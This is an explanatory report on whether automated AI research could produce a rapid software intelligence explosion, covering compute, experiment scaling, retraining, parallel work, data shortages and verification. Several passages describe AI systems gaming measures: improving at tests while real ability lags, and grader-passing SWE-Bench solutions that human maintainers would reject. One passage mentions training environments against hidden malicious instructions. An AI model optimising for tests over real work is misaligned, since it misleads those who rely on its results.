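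Companies also have to wait for construction. Data centres that need more than a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, usually take several years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. It puts the build time at four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site, which should be ready in late 2029 or 2030, and two years for an expansion in Abilene, Texas. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. A company that ordered new capacity when its research began to accelerate would therefore not have it within the first year. It would still receive the chips it had ordered earlier, so the compute available during an explosion depends largely on decisions made years before.

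### Forecasts if compute slows down

Growth in compute may also slow before AI systems can do all the research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how this would change forecasts of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute had grown at steady rates up to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows. Under this assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

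In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the earlier trend implied. For an 80% success rate, the delay grows from four years to seven, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress towards it has to happen in the years of slow growth.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with one set of methods. In both families, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the theory's link between compute and ability when algorithms stay the same, but it does not test the assumption that only compute improves algorithms. That assumption rules out a software intelligence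 explosion from the start, so the forecast shows what would happen if labour could not replace compute at all. If labour could replace even some compute, the delays would be shorter.

More recent data also cast doubt on the exact dates. The forecast relies on a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. For the theory to hold, compute must also have started growing more than twice as fast. If it did not, something else, such as better training methods, sped up progress, and slower compute growth would delay the milestones by less than forecast.

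## Whether small experiments and parallel work can replace large, slow training runs

A company with plenty of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would want to learn from small experiments, shorten its training runs and divide the work among as many agents as possible. But a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, a shorter run may produce a worse model, and some research cannot start until earlier research has finished. The limit on small experiments matters most for the argument about chips, because Whitfill and Wu reach opposite conclusions about how well labour replaces compute depending on whether they assume experiments have to grow with the largest models.

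### How a small run predicts a large one

Researchers can predict a large training run because a model's test loss usually falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Some of the loss never goes away, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to shrink by the same percentage each time compute increases tenfold:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that remains however much compute is used, and *A* and α are numbers that researchers fit to their results. A larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. If *E* is subtracted from the loss, the results lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A team can therefore train several small models, draw the line and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger model.

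The team judges a new method by drawing one line for the old method and another for the new one, then measuring how much less compute the new one needs to reach the same loss. If the lines are parallel, a method that halves the compute for a small model will also halve it for a large one. The saving grows with scale if the new line is steeper and shrinks if it is shallower, in which case the new method becomes worse than the old one beyond some size.

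Small runs can mislead in either direction. In a review of software progress, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many methods look good in small runs and fail in large ones. The company then wastes a large test but discovers the mistake. If a method looks useless in small runs but would have worked in a large one, the company may never find out, because nobody runs the large test. Epoch AI suggests that learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into useful assistants, would have seemed a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

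Testing in stages limits the harm from the first kind of mistake. For example, a team might start with 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and drop most of the remaining ideas at each stage.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Chip-hours per test | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny models | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Small models | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Medium models | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Large models | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

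The whole programme uses 15,000 chip-hours, whereas testing every idea on a large model would use a million. If each of the first three stages wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ideas, about five of the ten survive to the end. The team gets about half of the improvements with 1.5% of the compute. That is well worthwhile unless the five lost ideas were worth far more than the five kept, which could happen if the most valuable ideas show little benefit in small models.

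### Where past gains came from

The best evidence on this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made training language models so much more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that gain from better algorithms at about 20,000-fold in roughly a decade.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its parts with older versions. These parts included the formula each artificial neuron applies, the method for keeping signals in a steady range, and the way the model tracks word order. They also changed how quickly the model adjusts at each point in training and the rule for adjusting it. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference. They also replaced the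 whole transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017.

Together, the improvements made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for inventions that were not part of the experiments, including better training data, brought the total to about 76 times. That left most of the 20,000-fold gain unexplained.

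Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) for the transformers. As training compute increased, loss fell faster for the transformer than for the LSTM (fitted slopes α of 0.093 and 0.067). The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The slopes imply that its advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its training compute. Restoring four of the older parts barely changed the slope, so the improvements that had replaced them seem to be worth about the same at any scale.

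They identified one other scale-dependent change by calculation. A company has to divide its training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that model size and text should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues extended all their results to the scale of leading models in 2023:

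| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

By this estimate, two scale-dependent changes produced 88% of the gain. The 2024 study had credited the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total. Epoch AI points out that statistical estimates of this kind tend to assume an improvement is worth the same at every scale.

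The share of the gain that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is more reliable than the total gain. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends results from small runs by about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the two slopes is up to a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the lines still pass through a point within the experiments' range. Epoch AI's review quotes a total of over 20,000 times, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few researchers have studied how best to train LSTMs at different sizes, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all their checks.

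### Software progress when chips stop growing

If these results are right, some of what researchers have measured as software progress came from growth in chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern method, with nothing new invented after the first model. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

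A pessimist could go further and argue that software would improve far too slowly for an explosion. The 2.6-fold gain from everything else, spread over 11 years, is about 9% a year. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might raise that to about 26% a year, based on published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

This goes too far, because even without more chips, a company can use a new scale-dependent idea and get the gain it offers at the company's present scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017. That is more than six doublings, compared with about eight and a half for the 352-fold gain in the table (which uses a slightly different comparison). A company with a fixed stock of chips would miss the later growth in the gain but could still get most of it, measured in doublings,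 if it found the idea.

Small experiments would have been enough to notice the transformer. Its advantage and steeper slope both appear in models with under 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, though they knew in advance what to look for. The better balance between model size and text was harder to spot. The 2020 rule and the better one give similar results at the model sizes used to derive the 2020 rule, and they separate only in larger runs. Later researchers blamed the mistake partly on the small models and partly on flaws in the method, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. A careful team of AI researchers could fix such flaws without more chips, but it would need more chips to train larger models.

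Small runs therefore seem better at showing that an idea is good than at showing how good it is. That would often be enough for a company choosing what to test next, but it is less reassuring for one deciding what to put into an expensive run, since a modest error in the slope changed the predicted gain by a factor of more than 70. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such ideas harder to discover and less rewarding.

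### Better data as a rival explanation

Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Its reviewer's best guess is that software now improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. At ten times a year, software would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The two models' designs look too similar for algorithms alone to explain that much improvement.

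Companies have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter, or generate with other models, to suit particular tasks. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best version of the argument that better data has driven progress in AI. One of Epoch AI's own examples is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities using about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI also notes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which data quality explains better than scale.

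The disagreement affects how much a company could do with small runs. If most progress comes from better data, a company with a fixed stock of chips might keep improving its models by writing better training exercises. If it comes from scaling up a few algorithms, the same company would soon run short of gains. Neither explanation fully accounts for the numbers. DistilBERT's compute saving depended on BERT having been trained first, so copying a larger model reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without producing new ones. Some studies that try to exclude such copies still find very fast progress. The gains from better data could also depend on scale.

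Epoch AI's reviewer now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible. Faster software progress raises the estimates of *r*, the returns to research, but existing models leave out the contribution of larger training runs, and accounting for it lowers those estimates. The reviewer gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year. Davidson gave a range of 10–40% for a similar event, so their estimates differ less than their arguments do.

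### What a small contest can show

METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which the agents' gains soon levelled off, took its task from a public "speedrun" contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. The contest suits agents unusually well because each trial is short and scored by training time. It also doesn't require judging whether an improvement will carry over to a larger model, which may be the most expensive part of the work at a leading company. Success at the speedrun would therefore be weak evidence about whether agents can improve a frontier model. The levelling off is just as hard to interpret, since the agents may have run out of ideas or there may have been little room left to speed up the small model's training.

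### Shortening the training run

Even if small experiments guided research perfectly, a company would still have to train the models that carry out the next round of research. Chan and colleagues say this training can take three months or more. In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this delay, but each has a drawback for the company.

*Using efficiency gains to save time.* In Eth and Davidson's earlier example, a company with a 30-fold efficiency gain uses a factor of three to shorten its training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. A shorter run on the same chips uses less compute, so if the improvement is scale-dependent, shortening the run also shrinks the efficiency gain. If the improvement grows with compute as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, the gain at a third of the compute would be only about 20-fold,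 leaving a factor of about 6.5 for a better model. The company could still save time this way, but it would give up more model improvement than their figures imply.

*Using more chips at once.* A company could also finish a training run sooner by taking chips from other work. If it normally trains on half of its chips for 90 days, it could in principle train on all of them for 45, but it would have no chips left for experiments during that time. Training also proceeds in steps, each starting from the model that the last step produced. Extra chips can make a step larger or faster, but the steps must still run one after another.

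The company can improve a model after training by fine-tuning it, giving it better instructions or building better tools around it. Eth and Davidson report that a single improvement of this kind often raises performance in a particular field as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. The gains may not extend to other fields, and the model may need more computing to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, but used much more computing each time they ran. This is a serious drawback for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because if each AI researcher needs ten times as much computing to think a problem through, the company can run only a tenth as many.

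Eth and Davidson also mention a more radical possibility, in which AI researchers design systems directly instead of training them. That would remove the delay, but it would mean abandoning the methods behind nearly all recent progress.

### How much delay retraining adds

The one extra software doubling that Davidson allowed for retraining would make acceleration take only about 20% longer, assuming companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also considers the case where they don't. In its spreadsheet model, AI systems suddenly take over all the research while training runs are still long, and half of the computing power goes to research and half to further training.

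The table gives the time from full automation until the model's equations produce infinite progress. In reality, progress would reach some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
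| 2 | 3 months | not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Long runs make the explosion take about three times as long, and month-long runs about twice as long, but neither prevents it. The difference between 5 months and 16 matters to a government trying to respond. That difference depends partly on a choice companies make in advance, because a company that had already cut its runs to a month would avoid much of the delay.

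The model may understate the delay because it assumes the company can keep training an existing system. Starting each generation from scratch would take longer. Forethought also assumes that training can be spread across enough chips to finish quickly, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't. The model may also overstate the delay, because it leaves out improvements made after training, which could speed up research while the next large run is still going.

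### Dividing research among many agents

The steps of a training run have to happen in order, and the economist Phil Trammell thinks the same problem applies to research as a whole. His argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026) starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two identical research teams may make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

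Most models of the loop already allow for some duplication of work. Davidson and Houlden count a thirtyfold increase in workers as only a 2.8-fold gain. But in their model, each further thirtyfold increase brings another 2.8-fold gain, without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes.

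Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the usual model. At any time, people or AI systems can usefully divide up, carry out at once and recombine only so much research effort. Progress depends on the available effort or the ceiling, whichever is lower. Better tools, which he calls "parallelization technology", raise the ceiling. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use more agents. He thinks that in the past the ceiling rose fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by supplying AI researchers faster than anyone learns how to organise them.

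The ceiling has two main causes in AI research. One is that experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If an improvement takes ten week-long experiments in a row, a million agents need ten weeks to find it, the same as ten agents. They can pursue many improvements at once, but they cannot finish any one sooner without faster experiments. Reliable small experiments would help here too, since ten one-day tests would take ten days.

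The other cause is coordination, because agents have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems have some advantages over people at this, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share their records instantly. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling by a large amount, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to think alike, though, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

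### How long the ceiling could delay an explosion

Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough for progress to accelerate, the explosion comes later, though Trammell gives no figure for the delay. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

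Forethought's toy model of research papers shows how much the rate could matter. The table uses the model's explosive version, with an added ceiling that already limits progress at the start. In that version, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months, and each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last. The growth rates are invented.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
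|---|---|---|
| 2 times (as fast as the number of AI researchers) | 25% shorter | about 7.5 months |
| 1.6 times | 6% shorter | about 15 months |
| 1.5 times | the same | 20 months |

If the ceiling rises moderately more slowly, the time needed doubles, and if it rises slightly more slowly still, the acceleration disappears completely. The delay would be shorter if the one-off rise that Trammell expects kept the ceiling out of reach for the first few doublings. Measurements of *r* alone therefore cannot settle whether there will be an explosion, even if they are above 1.

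Trammell points out that AI could speed up research in ways other than enlarging the workforce. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, with better judgement about what to try, and companies could deliberately train agents to think differently from one another. In an online discussion of his argument, one commenter replied that agents might eventually share memories and internal states directly instead of exchanging written messages, which could remove most of the coordination problem. Experiments that depend on one another would then be the main constraint. Agents that help raise the ceiling would also benefit from their own work, although Trammell notes that this research has a ceiling too.

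He proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and the same fixed amount of time. Researchers could see how many agents can work before they start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. NanoGPT would be a better test of coordination than of how much waiting for results slows research, because its experiments are short. To measure the effect of waiting, a company could count how many of the improvements in its latest model its researchers could have found without first knowing the results of the others.

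## Whether a shortage of data would limit the loop

Even a company with plenty of AI researchers and fast experiments needs data to train its next model, and it uses three kinds. Text, mostly from the internet, gives a model general knowledge during pretraining. Step-by-step records of tasks, which researchers call trajectories, show how somebody did the work as well as the result, such as how an analyst built a finished spreadsheet. Feedback from the world shows whether an attempt succeeded, for example whether a program ran or a customer bought the product.

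Models need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel calculates from DeepMind's Chinchilla results that making a model infinitely large would cut the data it needs only about tenfold. After pretraining, teaching a model each further skill still takes hundreds of experts to write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes.

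A shortage of data could slow AI research itself, or it could stop the resulting systems from learning other kinds of work. These problems are separate, so a company might have AI systems that are the world's best AI researchers but none that could run a hotel.

### Three kinds of shortage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. In a quantity shortage, a company needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty. In a quality shortage, it needs better demonstrations of skills that its data already includes. In a coverage shortage, it has no examples of a particular skill.

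Forethought then considers at which of three stages each shortage could matter. First, AI systems have to become as good as people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion may then follow inside a data centre. Finally, the resulting systems have to learn thousands of other jobs.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the same gains | May require new data for many parts of research, if skills transfer poorly between tasks |
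| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | Human writing becomes less relevant as AI systems invent new techniques |
| Spread to other work | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | Missing for most jobs at first, but AI systems would need little of it |

Forethought is least confident about the first phase. It says a lack of data "might significantly delay" the automation of AI research, because companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research taste. Its claim that a lack of data will not prevent an explosion applies mainly once AI systems match human researchers.

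Its argument that the quantity of data would not limit the loop is fairly strong. Better software, by definition, achieves the same results with less computing power and less data, so a software loop does not need a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not train on vastly more data anyway.

But Forethought accepts that much of what researchers measure as software progress may have come from better data, as Epoch AI has argued. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend assume that data will keep improving at the same pace, even after AI systems have learned most of what people can show them.

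### Beyond the best human examples

Companies have improved their data mainly by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI training. The startup Mechanize turns real software into exercises for AI systems. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data a company can readily get from experts or from things people have built.

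To go above that ceiling, AI systems have to make the data themselves. A system might think about a problem for a long time, produce a better solution than it could give immediately, and pass that solution to its successor as a training example. It could also write problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects both methods to work, though more slowly than learning from experts, and the first uses a lot of scarce computing power.

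Forethought argues that a lack of human examples slows progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat better, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of examples makes each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

The argument depends on the handicap staying the same size. In this example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps before they took equally long, but a much smaller increase would be enough if progress accelerated only slightly. With returns to research (*r*) of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by about 12% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. The handicap could grow if each generation had to think for longer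 than the last to improve on its own training data. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a shortage of data would be a small handicap. In many fields, the training data is already nearly as good as humans can make it, and Forethought thinks it plausible that progress in those fields has not slowed. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

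### The paradigm tax

Today's models learned about the transformer mainly from the millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote after the original paper came out. If AI researchers replace the transformer with something better, no such material will exist for the new design. Forethought calls the extra work needed to make up for this the "paradigm tax".

For example, AI researchers might invent a design that halves the cost of training. The next generation of AI researchers would be trained on only a few papers about the new design, so they would make more mistakes with it than with the transformer. To correct this, the company could have its systems write thousands of tutorials, sample programs and worked experiments, then train on them. This would use up part of the saving, and if it would use up all of it, the company would keep the transformer. Either way, progress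 would be slower than a forecast that ignores the cost of this extra data would suggest.

The need for many examples of each new method would slow AI systems most early in an explosion. Forethought starts the explosion at the point where a company's AI systems alone could make a year's progress as fast as its human researchers alone. It expects AI systems to reach that point through their numbers, speed and knowledge, while still needing far more examples than a person to learn something new. They could therefore match people on today's methods, invent new ones, and then fall behind people at using them. Once AI systems can learn from a few examples, this delay disappears. They might then learn new methods faster than people do, because thousands of copies could practise at once.

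A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned whether the loop could get that far. The reader argued that research taste in a fast-moving field depends on learning quickly from few examples, so progress might not start to accelerate until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. Forethought answered a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, and that without people, AI systems would get by through constant testing and very long thinking.

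Both solutions have a drawback that Forethought's estimate for data may not reflect. If people keep doing the hardest parts of the work, those parts limit how much the whole process can speed up, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI systems compensate with more testing and thinking, they need more chips.

### Learning to do research

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI systems must first learn from data how to do research well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, sets out his case. AI research combines many skills that people learn from experience, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies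 that nobody has done yet, so even a system that learns efficiently from data would not have the data it needs.

Reed's example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, described the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, he suspects the AI company would need months of recordings to begin. The first attempt at training would fail, and the company would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects delays like these to lengthen the process by several years.

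The example is weaker evidence about a software loop than about AI progress in general, because researchers working with a fixed stock of chips do not need to know how to make them. An AI company also employs the experts whose skills it wants to record. As Forethought points out, it can watch its automated researchers fail at real research and prepare training material for those failures. Reed's argument applies better to research taste and to coordinating large projects, since a company's records contain few complete examples of either. On these skills, he and Forethought disagree mostly about how long the delay would be.

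Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic about creating the missing experience. In an interview with Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he suggests training AI systems on many small research tasks, such as improving a model the size of GPT-2 on eight chips. Each task gives a score, and partial progress is visible, as it often isn't in a mathematical proof. He expects the skills to transfer to full-scale research fairly well but not amazingly well. He thinks AI systems can already match mediocre researchers but lack the best researchers' intuition about the details of experiments.

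Patel objected that some valuable ideas take much longer to validate than a small task allows. One example is scaling laws, the patterns that let researchers predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Greenblatt replied that such ideas are simple compared with deep mathematical concepts, and that AI research depends more on careful engineering and good intuition. Patel had long doubted that the loop could keep accelerating, partly because he thinks most recent progress depends on data from human experts. After the debate, he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that several years of progress could happen in one.

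Training on scored tasks may also bias the research. *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary, argues that automated research would by default focus on whatever it can measure.

Training data is also lacking for long projects. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a reply to *AI 2027*, argues that the scenario's superhuman coder would need data from projects lasting months, and that the shortage could delay its arrival by years or even decades. The length of tasks that models can complete has kept growing quickly, so the shortage has not stopped progress on shorter work. It is uncertain whether the training methods used for shorter work will also work for projects lasting months, because each attempt would take so long.

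### Checked answers, simulated practice and real users

Companies already use several shortcuts to make data or get more out of it. The simplest is to have a model generate answers and keep only those that pass a check. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts, a thousand attempts produce about 50 correct solutions, and training on them makes the next model more likely to succeed. The method produces nothing if the model never succeeds, which is one reason companies pay experts for examples that raise its chance of finding an answer.

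Generating checked data also uses chips. Transformer reports guesses that generating data takes around 20% of AI companies' computing power. Easing a shortage of data this way therefore makes the shortage of chips worse.

Simulated environments let an AI system practise a whole task and receive a score. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of the system can attempt it from the same starting point. Coding meets this condition because each one can work on its own copy of the program. Shopping on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept testing its checkout. A company can instead build imitations of popular websites and office software. This takes a lot of labour today, though better coding agents could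 do much of it.

Experts are still scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. McIntyre told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists in such attacks to hire, and that building environments too quickly would "just produce slop".

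Deployed products provide real tasks and feedback. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. According to Patel, it receives more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train it to do the same narrow job. A single customer's work produces far too little data to train a model this way, even when it would be enough to train a new employee. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models, and says this use currently does almost nothing to improve them.

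Two newer methods might help a model learn more from each customer. One trains the model to make the same predictions it made after a long working session, but without the record of that session, so that the lessons become part of the model. In the other, which Patel calls "dreaming", a model builds a simulation of its job and practises there. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it had played dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Patel considers dreaming much more speculative for ordinary work, which is far harder to simulate than a game.

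How much help each shortcut offers depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Generated data that passes a check | Simulated environments | Data from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | Plentiful | Plentiful | Plentiful for coding |
| Small AI experiments | Available when the task has a score | Available | Available from the company's own research |
| Choosing research directions | Scarce | Only in simplified form | Few examples, with slow results |
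| Using websites and office software | Available inside a simulation | Requires imitations of the software | Available if customers allow it |
| Running a business, winning court cases or elections | Mostly unavailable | No realistic version exists | Takes months or years to produce |

AI research is among the better-supplied fields, except for choosing research directions. Many other jobs are not.

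### What an isolated data centre could learn

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay published two months before Transformer's report, centers on the difference between AI research and other work. Reed makes a narrower claim in it than he made to Transformer. He accepts that companies may automate AI research completely, but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed predicts that AI systems cut off from the economy would keep improving at tests while their ability to do real work lagged behind.

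Reed's first reason is that people have written about most jobs without recording how they do them. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. For other jobs, he compares the available data to chess commentary without the games. A model may write well about a board game's strategy and still play the game badly. He also excludes some marketing, communications and legal work from his argument, since an AI company can do this work for itself and learn from the results.

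His second reason is that some information does not exist until somebody tries something. A company learns whether customers want a product by offering it to them, and a simulation cannot supply the answer if its designer does not already know it. Tests are an imperfect replacement, even in coding. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects.

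Forethought replies that a method of learning can spread to new fields even when a trained model cannot. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but DeepMind used the same self-play method, AlphaZero, to master both games. Researchers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images and robot control. AI researchers could develop a more efficient learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, and on a few real jobs. If it worked on all of them, it would probably work elsewhere. Reed doubts that an isolated data centre would have real problems varied enough to show which learning method is best.

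A better learning method would greatly reduce the data needed for each job, which answers the objection that AI systems need millions of examples of every job. Some data would still be needed, and Forethought suggests that a thousand people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would provide about 300 years of experience in four months. That might be enough for jobs whose results appear within days. But a thousand lawyers recorded for four months would not show a two-year court case from beginning to end, and recordings of existing practice cannot show what would have happened if somebody had tried another approach.

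Companies may also refuse to share their data, because what they know about their business protects them from competitors. Forethought illustrates one obstacle with three imaginary companies that supply the sandwich industry with bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 because it now controls the only scarce ingredient. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less and would earn more by refusing to sell. A deal that could benefit everyone may therefore fail, though Forethought is unsure how realistic the example is.

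Forethought expects many companies to accept a different arrangement, in which the AI company trains a system on a customer's data for that customer's use alone. This would be slower than pooling data from many firms, but once one firm in an industry had such a system, its competitors would find it hard to do without one. Forethought guesses that AI systems would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed gives no date, but expects the process to be laborious and expensive. He thinks AI companies may enter some industries themselves, where they could collect the data without asking anyone for it.

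## Whether research can be judged as fast as it is produced

AI systems can generate their own training data most easily where a computer can check the answers. Automated research similarly needs a way to identify which of, say, a thousand changes to a training method were improvements. Researchers now do much of this checking themselves, by reading results, doubting some of them and asking for another test. A company that automated the experiments but not the checking would pile up results that nobody had assessed. If it automated the checking badly, each generation of its systems would build on the previous generation's mistakes.

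Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, 10 of which are real improvements, and adopts every change that passes. If 90% of the real improvements and 10% of the other changes pass, the company adopts 9 improvements and 99 changes that do nothing or cause harm. Only about 8% of the changes it adopts are improvements. If extra AI labour raises the number of changes tested to 10,000 without adding any real improvements, that share falls below 1%.

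### From passing tests to choosing a direction

Some kinds of research output are much easier to check than others. In the table, a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks.

| Research output | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run the tests, often within minutes | Faults that no test covers |
| A faster training run | Time the run and compare the test loss | Harm to abilities that the loss doesn't measure, and savings that shrink at larger scale |
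| A higher benchmark score | Run the model on the tasks | Faulty tasks, and answers the model saw in training |
| A paper's claim | Have an expert study the paper, code and data, perhaps for days | Flaws that only a repeat of the work would expose |
| A choice of research direction | Pursue it and see what comes of it, perhaps for years | What the rejected directions would have produced |

The first three checks run on a computer and cover much of the daily work of improving a model. The last two depend heavily on people and leave more room for dispute.

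*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs, and ranks the signals these systems use to judge their results. The most reliable are formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs. Running the code comes next, followed by learned judges, which are AI models that grade other models' work. A model's confidence in its own answer is the least reliable. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification", and the strongest gains in the papers came from systems with the most reliable signals.

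One experiment in the survey tested the bottom of this ranking. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they already had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new content again.

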